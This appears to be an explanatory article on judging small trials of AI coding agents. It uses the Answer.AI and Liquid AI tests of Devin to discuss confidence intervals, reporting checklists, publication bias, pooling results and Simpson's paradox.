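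Other parts of the guidance don't apply to agent trials. A medical pilot prepares for a larger trial, so Eldridge and colleagues advise against using it to test whether a treatment works. A 20-task agent trial may be the only trial a team runs, and it is usually meant to find out whether the agent works. Eldridge and colleagues also warn against strict thresholds, which a pilot can miss by chance. The billing team can use a strict threshold because it has calculated how often chance would lead to the wrong decision. Calling a small agent trial a "pilot" would be misleading unless a larger one is planned. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* criticizes some medical studies for using the word only because they are small.

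Eldridge and colleagues advise against asking participants whether they think they were blinded, because the answers largely reflect how well the treatment worked. Asking graders to guess who wrote each fix has a similar weakness, because a maintainer who expects agents to write bad code may guess "agent" for every bad fix, even without recognising the agent's style.

DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for small studies of AI in live medical care, is a closer match in subject. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They treat the doctors who use a system as study participants, because the doctors' experience can affect how well the system works. A report of an agent trial should likewise describe who wrote the requests and how long they had used the agent.

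DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues, covers systems that advise a doctor, who then decides. Its questions about how often users follow the advice have no direct equivalent when an agent changes code by itself. It also allows changes to a system during an early study, provided the researchers report them. That suits a team still learning how to use an agent, but a team estimating a success rate would be combining results from different versions of the agent.

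Following a checklist doesn't make a trial good, as Vasey and colleagues stress. A team that didn't do something, such as repeat runs, can simply say so.

### What the Answer.AI report included

The main strength of the report by Husain and colleagues is its task table, which lets readers regrade the inconclusive tasks. The report also discloses which successes came first, so readers can recalculate the result without them.

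Most of the other items are missing or incomplete:

- The post gives no version of Devin and no exact dates. Readers have only its publication date, 8 January 2025, and the statement that the test took a month.
- The team doesn't explain how it chose the tasks, or what it would have counted as a good enough result.
- The table summarises the requests instead of quoting them, and one entry leaves out the details of the prompt "for brevity".
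- Nearly every entry says "I" without a name, so readers can't tell how many tasks each of the three people set and graded.
- The post mentions help only in passing, and rarely says how much a task received.
- It includes no logs, total cost or confidence interval.

The number of tasks is also slightly uncertain. On another page, Husain and colleagues describe the post as impressions of Devin "after giving it 20+ tasks". This may just be loose wording, but if there were five more tasks, the success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 32%, depending on how many of them succeeded.

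The Answer.AI team decided to keep using tools that let developers direct the work, such as Cursor. This decision implies a comparison with Devin, but the post gives no success count for Cursor. The team finished one of Devin's failed tasks in Cursor and thought another would have succeeded there, but it didn't try both tools on all 20 tasks. The decision may have been right for Answer.AI, but another company would need a paired trial before relying on it.

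### From three tasks to a headline

In *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Tangermann quoted all three counts before converting them into a 15% success rate. The article gave no interval, though the exact one, 3% to 38%, would have added only a few words.

The article also said that Answer.AI had found Devin slower than any human coder. Answer.AI's post reports that Devin often took days on seemingly simple tasks, but it gives a human's completion time for only one task.

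TweakTown reported one trial as if it were two. Its article, based on a story in The Register, first said that three data scientists from Answer.AI had tested Devin on 20 tasks. It then described "another analysis", by Husain, Flath and Whitaker, as following a similar pattern. Those are the same three people, and it was the same trial. A reader who believed the article might add the results together and get six successes in 40 tasks, with an interval of 6% to 30%, which is too narrow because only 20 tasks were run.

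A reporter could avoid all these problems by writing, "Devin completed three of 20 tasks at one small company, and 20 tasks are too few to tell whether it would usually complete one in 30 or one in three."

### Ten tasks at Liquid AI

*Testing Devin* (December 2024) reports a similar trial by an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, who gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application. One succeeded, one partly succeeded and eight failed, at a total cost of $212. The successful task, the simplest of the ten, was to create a stand-in database for tests, and the engineer merged the result without changes. On the partly successful task, the engineer thought of a better design halfway through and finished the work by hand.

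The exact 95% interval for one success in ten runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. The post described the results as disappointing and Devin as far worse than the engineer working with Claude.

Four months later, the same engineer wrote in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) that Liquid AI had kept its subscription. The engineer had learned to break large jobs into smaller ones and to have two or three copies of Devin try different approaches at once, and was now also paying $500 a month to use Devin on personal projects. Devin still failed at routine jobs, such as upgrading a common code-checking tool.

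The advice in the second post was to expect Devin to do 30% to 50% of the work, which is different from succeeding on 30% to 50% of tasks. An agent that always does half of each job and leaves the rest to a person would score zero out of ten if success meant a finished change. It could still be worth paying for if finishing its work takes less time than starting from scratch. The second post was about whether Devin could help the engineer with a task, whereas the first trial tested whether it could replace them.

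The engineer says their view changed because they learned to use Devin. But Cognition released Devin 2.0 in April 2025, the month of the second post, and the product may have improved in other ways since December, so we can't tell from the two posts how much each cause contributed. A company could measure the effect of learning by giving the current version to both newcomers and experienced users, with randomly assigned tasks. To measure the effect of changes in the product, it would need both versions, and the vendor may no longer offer the old one.

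Another problem with rerunning an old trial is that, as Kapoor and colleagues note, an agent with internet access can look up more each year. An agent that tried the Answer.AI tasks today could find the post about them, which explains that the Railway deployment is impossible.

### Which trials get published

Someone who tests an agent and gets roughly the expected result has little reason to write about it. People are more likely to publish surprising results, so a collection of published trials can be biased even if every trial in it is sound.

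Suppose 100 teams each give 20 tasks to an agent with a true success rate of 30%, and only those that see three successes or fewer are surprised enough to publish. About 11 teams would publish, with an average success rate of 13%. Their combined results would be about 28 successes in 220 tasks, with a 95% Wilson interval of 9% to 18%, which excludes the true rate. The bias is smaller if publication is less selective. If half of the surprised teams and a tenth of the others publish, the average published rate is 25%.

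Vendors have the opposite incentive. If ten customers each ran a 20-task trial of the same agent and the vendor advertised the best result, that result would average 46%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) warns that studies showing productivity gains may be more likely to appear, particularly when vendors run them. Nobody knows which bias is stronger for coding agents, so readers can't correct reported results by adding or subtracting a few points.

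One published trial can also prompt another report. A Stanford researcher who had used Devin for a month wrote *Hands-on Experience with Devin* after the Answer.AI post "resonated". The report sorts Devin's failures into types, such as poor communication and poor planning, but gives no count of successes. It is useful for deciding what to watch for in a trial, but it doesn't independently confirm the 15%.

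Researchers who combine many studies can use Egger's test to look for missing results. Small studies vary more by chance, so if the unfavourable ones stay unpublished, the remaining small studies will lean in the favourable direction. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) used the test on studies of how AI affects learning to program and found no sign of missing results (P = 0.585). Because the test compares small studies with large ones, it would be little use for a dozen trials with 20 tasks each.

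Registering each trial before it starts is a better remedy because the register shows how many trials never reported a result. Medical journals already require this for clinical trials. A company can keep its own register in a spreadsheet so that its managers don't remember only the most striking trials.

### When small trials can be combined

Five teams in one company could each run 20 tasks and combine them into a trial of 100. They would need to use the same version of the agent, the same success rule and the same limits on help, and to include every team's result. If each team draws its tasks at random, the company can estimate the agent's overall success rate by weighting each team's rate by that team's share of the work.

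For a claim about companies in general, the tasks from each company form a cluster. With an ICC of 0.3, 100 tasks from five companies provide about as much information as 15 independent tasks, while 100 tasks from 20 companies provide about as much as 45. Readers therefore learn less about a typical company from a few published trials than the total number of tasks suggests.

Adding the Answer.AI and Liquid AI counts gives four successes in 30 tasks, or 13%, with an exact interval of 4% to 31%. If the unclear and partial results count as successes, the total is eight in 30, or 27%. Neither figure has a clear meaning, because the trials used different kinds of task and different standards, and both teams decided for themselves whether to publish. The similarity of the two trials' success rates doesn't solve this, because trials this small could easily give similar results even if the true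 rates were far apart.

Adding counts can even reverse a comparison. Suppose two companies test a new agent and an old one:

| | New agent | Old agent |
|---|---|---|
| Company with easy tasks | 9 of 10 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Company with hard tasks | 12 of 40 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Added together | 21 of 50 (42%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

The new agent has a higher success rate at both companies but a much lower rate overall, because most of its tasks were hard. Listing the trials separately avoids this problem, known as Simpson's paradox, and lets readers give most weight to the company whose work resembles their own.

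### Questions for a reader

- Would anyone have published the trial if its result had been ordinary? If not, the count is an example of what can happen, and may be far from the typical rate.
- Had anyone seen the agent work before choosing the tasks? If so, a success still shows that the agent can do that task, but the success rate may be biased.
- Would the reader's own colleagues have accepted the successes? If only automated tests checked them, the rate at the reader's company will probably be lower.
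- How much did people help? A success rate that depends on their help can't justify leaving the agent unsupervised.
- Would changing one or two verdicts change the decision? If a team set its cut-off at 16 successes and got exactly 16, a single disputed fix decides the matter, and a second grader should look at the doubtful cases.
- Did both agents try the same tasks? Otherwise the one with the higher count may just have had easier work.
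- Who looked for damage? If nobody did, a report of no incidents gives no upper limit on the incident rate.
- Is the same version still available, and had its users worked with it before? If the agent has changed or the users were beginners, a poor result is a reason to run a new trial, not to reject the agent.
- Do two articles describe the same trial? If they do, the second adds no evidence.
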